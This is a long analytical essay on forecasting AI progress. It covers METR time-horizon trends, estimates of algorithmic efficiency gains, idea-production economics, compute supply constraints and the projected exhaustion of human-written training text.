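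METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, so a large gap in level is unsurprising. If the gap were constant, it would delay the forecast without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the METR line will become less and less reliable as a guide to real research work. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against the line, and METR found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in other domains. But those trends also came from benchmarks, so company records like OpenAI's are the better test. A few more quarters of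 these records would show whether the slopes differ.

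## Algorithmic progress and the research effort behind it

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computing power. It is one of the drivers behind the time-horizon line, and forecasters often treat it as a trend line of its own, rising about threefold a year. But it depends on researchers to find better methods and on computers to test them. A standard law in economics relating new ideas to research effort implies that methods can improve at a steady rate only while research effort keeps growing. The effect of slower hiring or slower hardware growth then depends on whether research is held back by a shortage of researchers or of computing power, and the evidence on that is poor.

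### Measuring a better method

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much computing power developers needed each year to reach a fixed result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019, developers could match the best image classifier of 2012 with a 44th of the computing power, so the power needed had halved about every 15 months. They thought this might greatly understate progress, because the method relies on comparison with an earlier model that reached the same result and so cannot count advances that make a result possible for the first time.

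Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical version. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for each model's error in predicting text:

error = (a / N^p) × e^(−ut) + (b / D^q) × e^(−vt)

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and t is the year. A year of better methods reduces the error as much as making the model e^(u/p) times as large and giving it e^(v/q) times as much text. Computing power is proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain, measured in computing power, is the product of those two factors. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the computing power needed for a fixed result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

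This equation uses only the date to represent better methods. The measured gain from them is the improvement left over after accounting for bigger models and more training text, much as economists measure productivity growth. So naming algorithmic progress as a driver of AI capabilities splits the trend into parts, but one of those parts is another line fitted to dates.

### Why the estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold

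Later studies used newer models and other measures of performance. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how time horizons rose with training compute within two families of models that share the same methods. They attributed the rest of the growth in METR's line to better methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew lines through the models that had reached each level of performance with the least compute so far. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviewed the estimates and added a best guess.

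| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× after a recalculation with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training as a whole, from time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, the later stages in which developers, for example, teach a model to reason. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the comparison because estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute. One early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation lets developers catch up with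 an existing model using much less compute, but it doesn't necessarily help them build a better one. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The data are also sparse, because developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extending a line through those two points would imply that training efficiency rises 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho also accepts the criticism that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill had argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

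*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler check for small models. It reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds two annual figures from outside Ho's study, a guess of about fourfold by Amodei in 2025 and an estimate of threefold from falling prices. A severalfold improvement each year therefore seems reasonable, but nobody can defend a precise number.

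### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains part of the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: some methods save more computing power as developers use more of it.

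Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed recent improvements to see how much each had contributed. Most made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Including other researchers' estimates for untested changes brought the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that they say an earlier study found for 2012–2023.

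Next they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extended this pattern to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
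| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Both help more as budgets grow, so measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after their discovery. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer while their budgets grow fourfold a year, their methods improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a standard Transformer.

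The results are extrapolated from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ operations to 2023 budgets of around 10²². When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers could change a lot. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning. Epoch AI points out that models became more capable in the following years even when training compute had grown little, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

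Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale. A forecast based on the past link between budgets and methods would then overstate how much algorithmic progress would slow, for the kind of reason Lucas gave.

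### The law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard law in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the algorithmic gain, so A = 3 means developers need a third of the original computing power. E is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much discovery speeds up as research input grows. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of discovery. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

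Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A:

growth of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

As methods improve, A^β rises and pulls the growth rate down. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises just as fast, which requires λ × growth of E = β × growth of A. So in the steady state

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth in A tends to return to this rate. If A grows faster, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, which slows A's growth, and the reverse happens if A grows more slowly. A fixed research effort could keep methods improving exponentially only if β = 0, and Bloom and colleagues found nothing like that in the chip industry.

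Suppose research input and the algorithmic gain have both been tripling every year, and λ and β both equal 1. Then the growth of research input halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3-fold to 1.73-fold a year. With these exponents each unit of research adds the same amount to A, and the arithmetic gives:

| Years after the slowdown | Research input | Algorithmic gain | Growth over the latest year | Old trend line |
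|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0× | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0× | 9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 1.9× | 27 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 30 | 1.8× | 243 |

After five years the old trend line is eight times too high. But in the first year the gain only drops from 3-fold to 2.5-fold, and current estimates are too uncertain to detect that. The slowdown would appear first in records of hiring and computing budgets. If research input stopped growing, methods would still improve by about 20% in the fifth year, and by less each year after that.

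With λ and β both at 0.5, the adjustment would take twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI research closes half the gap to its steady state within months because its inputs grow quickly.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that economists designed this law for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it could badly overstate the effect of a sudden surge in effort. This is less of a problem for predicting a slowdown, because a slowdown would bring AI research closer to the conditions the law was designed for.

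### What laboratories put in

Outsiders have only rough estimates of the research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues use a lower growth rate for OpenAI, 1.6-fold a year. These counts include sales and operations staff, so they show how fast the number of researchers grew only if researchers' share of staff stayed the same.

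For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, Ho and Whitfill put growth at about 2.3-fold a year for staff and 3.7-fold for computing power. They then needed to know how much each input matters. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly equal its effect on output. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which gives computing a share of 59%. Including shares granted to staff and excluding non-research employees raised this to about 75%, and they settled on 67%. In natural logarithms, research input then grew by

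0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year

or about 3.2-fold.

Most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of it in 2024. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI systems as research assistants, an input that has grown quickly in 2026.

### What research effort returns

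Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Doubling the research input eventually multiplies the algorithmic gain by 2^r. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of A by the growth of E. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) also developed statistical methods that allow for noise and sudden jumps, and applied them to several kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its value of r for software from their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, with the number of published papers as the research input.

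| What the estimate covers | r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.825 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Software in several fields | About 1.25 | *GATE* |
| Three fields of AI, from paper counts | 1.2 to 1.9 | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* |
| OpenAI, from staff and computing power | 0.95 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Leading laboratories | About 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |

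The paper-count estimates have wide ranges that include values both below and above 1. The OpenAI figure is the natural logarithm of a threefold gain (1.1) divided by 1.15. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, r is 2.0. At the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012–2023, r is about 0.6. OpenAI also borrows ideas from universities, whose research input has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting that research would lower the growth of E and so raise r.

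Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that often no available measure of research input predicts progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which research effort has no effect. This doesn't show that research effort is irrelevant, because when inputs and outputs both grow steadily, it is hard to test whether one affects the other. Still, the law's support comes more from economic reasoning and other industries than from AI data.

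Forecasters argue about r because the value 1 is a threshold once AI systems do the research themselves. But someone who only wants to know how a slowdown in research would affect the trend needs to know what counts as research input, not the value of r. If the law holds and research input grows half as fast, A eventually grows half as fast, whatever r is.

### Researchers or experiments?

Suppose a laboratory doubled its research staff but bought no more computers. The extra people might choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, which would mean researchers can substitute for computing power. Or they might just wait longer for a turn on the machines. In that case researchers and computing power are complements, and a shortage of either slows progress.

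Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether computing and labor are substitutes in AI research, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this response, and a value above 1 means the inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing would increase computing per employee by about 28%.

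Their second model replaced computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, which have become more expensive as those models have grown. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding experiments.

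Neither result is strong evidence. The data cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits so well. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

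Researchers' experience suggests that experiments are the bottleneck. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues' results also support this view, since a researcher with only small computers would have seen a much smaller advantage in the Transformer.

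The argument that researchers matter to algorithmic progress depends partly on how much they can learn from cheap tests. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand tests for the price of one full-size test. Better training data may also depend more on skilled work than on large experiments, although nobody has measured this well.

Even if research labour and computing are complements, how much a fixed supply of computing limits progress depends on how hard it is to replace one with the other. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a standard formula with a parameter ρ, which is more negative the harder this is. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited research labour with today's computers would speed up progress by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 but about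 1.4 at ρ = −2. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how strongly the inputs complement each other. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover, which would be much better evidence than company accounts.

### What each answer implies for the line

The next table shows the yearly gain after research has adjusted to a slowdown. It starts from a threefold yearly gain and uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI. Halving growth rates on a logarithmic scale lowers staff growth from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and growth in computing power from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

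| What limits research | Staff growth halves | Computing growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.7× | 3.0× |
| Both, with computing counting for two thirds | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| Experiments only | 3.0× | 1.7× |

Whitfill and colleagues assume the last row in their forecast of time horizons. They also note that the same investment pays for staff and computers, so the two may well slow together. If they do, the dispute matters much less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes such a joint slowdown around 2029. Annual growth in staff falls from 100% to 10%, and annual growth in computing falls from 2.6-fold to 2-fold and then further. METR gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight in research input. At the middle of that range, research input would initially grow nearly 40% more slowly, not counting any research that AI systems take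 over.

Slower growth in computing power could also reduce algorithmic progress without affecting research, if the best methods help only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality (A) or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If training compute then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000.

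A forecaster who uses effective compute therefore shouldn't assume that computing power and methods grow independently. Suppose growth in computing power slows from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves its exponential rate. If methods keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows sixfold. If the exponential rate for methods also halves, to about 1.7-fold a year, effective compute grows only about 3.5-fold. Over five years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 16.

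## Computing power, and what happens to the line if its growth slows

Computing power is the driver of AI progress that outsiders can measure best. It is still growing fast, but growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, and shortages of money, memory, packaging or electricity could slow it further. In Whitfill and colleagues' November 2025 forecasting model, halving the growth rate of a laboratory's computing power halves the growth rate of its models' time horizons. Time horizons have grown faster since growth in chip sales slowed, but chip sales are a poor measure of the computing power that leading laboratories use for research.

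### Where the growth comes from

On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown roughly sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate has about halved, from 1.79 to 0.92 a year. There are signs that it has fallen further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's latest figures, which run to July, include no sales of its new Rubin chips.

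Growth in computing power equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. The table splits growth for 2023 this way, using Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales. The recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and spending in those figures means capital spending by the largest cloud companies.

| Yearly growth in | Nvidia chips, late 2022 to late 2023 | Industry, recent years |
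|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4.6× | 1.7× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Computing power (the product) | 5.8× | 2.2× |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. Still, computing power per dollar grew at about the same rate in both periods, so nearly all of the slowdown came from slower growth in spending.

Growth in computing power can also be split into more chips and better chips. In 2023 Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful, mainly because customers moved from the A100 to the H100. But the H100 cost about twice as much, so computing power per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

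### Money, memory and electricity

Spending cannot grow by 70% a year for long. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to a June 2026 projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

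AI developers have also committed to spend very large sums on computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing fast, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had already slowed.

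Chip output has different limits. An AI chip consists of processor dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an advanced package that connects them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but about 12% of the supply of the most advanced processor dies. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024 and about 1.9-fold during 2025.

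Memory may since have become a tighter constraint than packaging. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's fell from 19% to 15%. Higher memory prices could explain the shift, but so could designers putting more memory on each chip. Manufacturers can build more packaging and memory plants, so these limits are more like the lens sizes that held back lithography than the empty chip area that Moore knew would run out. They can still slow growth for a year or two while the plants are built.

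Data centres also need connections to the electricity grid, which can take years to arrange. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Capacity roughly tripled each year, and two more years at that rate would take it to 17 gigawatts.

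Grid connections do not seem to have held back the largest sites yet. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier put the doubling time for leading AI supercomputers at nine months. But the record reflects only the site with the best power supply, and growth in total capacity could slow while the record keeps rising.

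### From computing power to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is the computing power used in training, A is the gain from better methods, and F is an unknown function. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then in logarithmic terms

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

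For A they use the idea-production law described in the previous section, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. The growth of A then settles at λ/β times the growth of that input. If a laboratory splits its research computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing power

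Horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio of their growth rates was roughly constant too. This requires γ to be constant, which is true only if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If F remains a power law after 2025, halving the growth rate of research computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

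Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. They cite Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.95 for λ/β. These values give a multiplier of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, and the following doubling times.

| Yearly growth in research computing power | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 14-fold | 3.6 months |
| 4-fold | 6.8 months |
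| 2.5-fold | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months |
| 1.3-fold (constant spending on ever better chips) | 3 years |

OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the formula nearly reproduces the seven-month doubling time of METR's original trend line. This is mildly encouraging because neither γ nor λ/β was fitted to that line.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

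Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation.

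The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models grew. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error in predicting text, given an ideal balance of model size and text. This raised the R² to 0.949. They made the correction after seeing the misfit, although they had a good technical reason for it.

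The comparison is better causal evidence than two lines rising together over the years. Training a larger model from the same recipe comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because computing power changes while almost everything else stays the same. But the comparison tests only the direct effect of training compute. At a λ/β of 0.95, nearly half the multiplier comes from experiments that lead to better methods, and comparing models with identical methods cannot test that half. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which account for much of the later growth in horizons.

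Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. They also tried a curve that lets the returns to computing power decline, which raised the R² to 0.972, though adding a parameter could easily do that. Under that curve, a slowdown in the growth of computing power delays the one-week horizon, at 50% success, by seven years instead of two.

### One month of work in 2033

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research computing power from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then took OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this path, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that.

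If the seven-month line continues unchanged, it reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in 2029. The slowdown in computing power growth moves that date to 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays one-month tasks by seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress toward it happens in the slow period. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend line then arrives a year late, in 2030, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late, in 2036. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. It depends on one company's spending plans, which can change within months.

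### What two steady lines cannot show

Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, whether or not one affects the other. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, for example, so the seven-month line rose about 2.5 times as fast as staff numbers on a logarithmic scale. Treating that ratio as causal could lead to a forecast that a hiring freeze would stop progress. Steady growth caused the same problem in Lafond and colleagues' data on solar panels. The claim that horizon growth would slow if growth in computing power slowed therefore rests on the two equations and the Llama and Qwen check, since the record of steady growth adds little evidence.

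Causation may also run the other way. Better models bring in revenue, which developers spend on chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large deals for more computing power. If better models cause some of the growth in computing power, the ratio between the two growth rates overstates how much growth in horizons would slow when chips run short.

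The model also leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding a human workforce that keeps growing at the old rate. Halving the growth of computing power then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result hardly depends on how much weight labour gets, because the workforce was growing slowly to begin with.

AI systems could make research labour grow much faster. In the extended model, if computing power initially grows fourfold a year and labour has two thirds of the weight in research, labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to cancel out the slowdown. With one third of the weight, it would have to grow about 60-fold a year. The original model rules out a takeoff driven by AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips, because it assumes that experiments are a strict bottleneck.

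Becker, one of the model's three authors, has since become less worried about a slowdown. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker grants that AI labour could outweigh a shortage of computing power, and expects remarkable milestones to arrive before a slowdown matters.

The dates support this for one-month tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four months, they reach a working month of about 167 hours in May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. This is consistent with the model, in which horizons keep growing at the old rate until growth in computing power slows. It gives much less reason to trust the line for milestones it puts in the 2030s.

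### Slower chip sales, longer horizons

If horizons followed chip sales, their doubling time should have lengthened from seven months to fourteen when sales growth halved after 2023. Instead it fell to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because chip sales don't measure the computing power a laboratory's researchers use.

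Each year's chip sales add to the stock of chips that laboratories can use, and that stock roughly tripled in 2025. Laboratories can also increase their share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power kept growing as fast as before when the growth of chip sales slowed.

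Only part of a laboratory's computing power goes to research, because it also needs some to serve customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two uses in 2025, but research had a larger share in 2024. If that share fell from, say, 65% to 50%, research computing power grew about 3.5-fold during 2025 while the total grew 4.5-fold. Chips can also take a quarter or two to go from sale to operation, and a model trained on them comes out later still.

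So the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled has not yet happened at the laboratory they studied, and their prediction remains untested. But their formula fits the steeper line poorly. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, it requires research computing power to grow about 14-fold a year, roughly three times the factor by which even OpenAI's total computing power grew in 2025.

Anthropic built several of the models at the top of METR's chart, and its computing power has probably grown faster than OpenAI's. Its spending on computing power reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already far exceeded the seven-month line in February. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos, which came out two months later.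 If so, Anthropic could not keep repeating that jump.

The other possibility is that the multiplier changed. Epoch AI's separate, steeper line for reasoning models fits this explanation, since developers may have found a way to get longer horizons from each unit of computing power. The model's forecast depends on a constant multiplier, so the model can't account for such a change without dropping that assumption. Slower growth in computing power would probably still slow the growth of horizons, but that growth would start from a different rate, and nobody has measured how much it would slow.

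### When a slowdown would reach the laboratories

The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows only until they hold all of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. They hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in about three years.

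After that, their growth depends on how fast the industry can make chips. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, fourfold annual growth would require spending to roughly triple every year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's world output. Moore used this kind of arithmetic in 1995 to argue that growth in chip revenue had to slow, and it is just as safe to conclude that spending growth must slow here, unless the whole economy starts growing enormously faster.

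Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly even then. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stops growing. Better chips still make each year's additions 30% larger than the previous year's, so the stock grows by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. If a laboratory's research computing power grew at those rates, the horizon's doubling time under the model would be about 16 months in the first year and two years in the third. The line would therefore bend gradually over several years.

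### Data for a fair test

A fair test would need quarterly figures for each laboratory's research computing power, separate from what it uses to serve customers, and the dates when new chips came into use. It would also need the horizons of each laboratory's models on a fixed set of tasks, and some measure of its research labour, including work by AI agents.

The growth of computing power would also have to change for a reason unrelated to how good the models were. The packaging shortage of 2024–2025 might have caused such a change. If it cut one laboratory's supply much more than another's, researchers could check whether the first laboratory's horizons grew more slowly a few quarters later. This would test how experiments affect methods, which the Llama and Qwen comparison could not.

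Laboratories have some of these data but rarely publish them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, and it gave three year-end figures for electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that researchers convert these figures to computing power by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold. Three annual totals are far too few to show whether a change in computing power comes before a change in time horizons.

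## The predicted shortage of training text

Language models learn mainly from human-written text, and developers' use of that text has grown much faster than the supply. In 2022 researchers predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. The limited supply has since reduced the gains from one stage of training, but AI has kept improving at the same pace, partly because developers found other things to train on.

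### How researchers dated the shortage

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the stock of text with projected demand. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or readers' votes. They estimated that digitised books held 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers 0.6 to 1 trillion and public computer code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. They assumed these three sources made up 30 to 50% of all high-quality text, as they did in the datasets developers were using at the time. Their central estimate of the total was 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The central figure follows if the three sources hold 3.6 trillion words and make up 40% of the total.

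The largest training dataset had about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes had been doubling every 16 months. Growing to 9 trillion words would take 2.2 doublings, or a little under three years, so the largest dataset would reach that size in 2025. The researchers' simulation, which allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, gave a median date of mid-2024 and a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025.

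They also used projected computing power to estimate demand for text. The best amount of text for a training run grows with the square root of computing power, so a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for ten times as much text. This method gave a median date of early 2024 for running out of high-quality text. For lower-quality text, the two methods gave median dates of 2032 and 2040.

### Why the date moved

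In 2024 Epoch AI, where the researchers worked, estimated the usable stock of training text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. Converted from words to tokens, the 2022 estimate was roughly 10 trillion.

The 2022 method assumed that developers would keep mixing web pages with books and papers in roughly equal parts, so the scarcity of books and papers limited how much web text counted as usable. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others showed that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these changes multiply the estimate by 10 to 25, which accounts for most of the increase.

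Both findings concerned how engineers chose and used text, not how much text was on the internet. The 2022 figure depended on those methods, which engineers could change, just as chipmakers had worked around the limits they faced.

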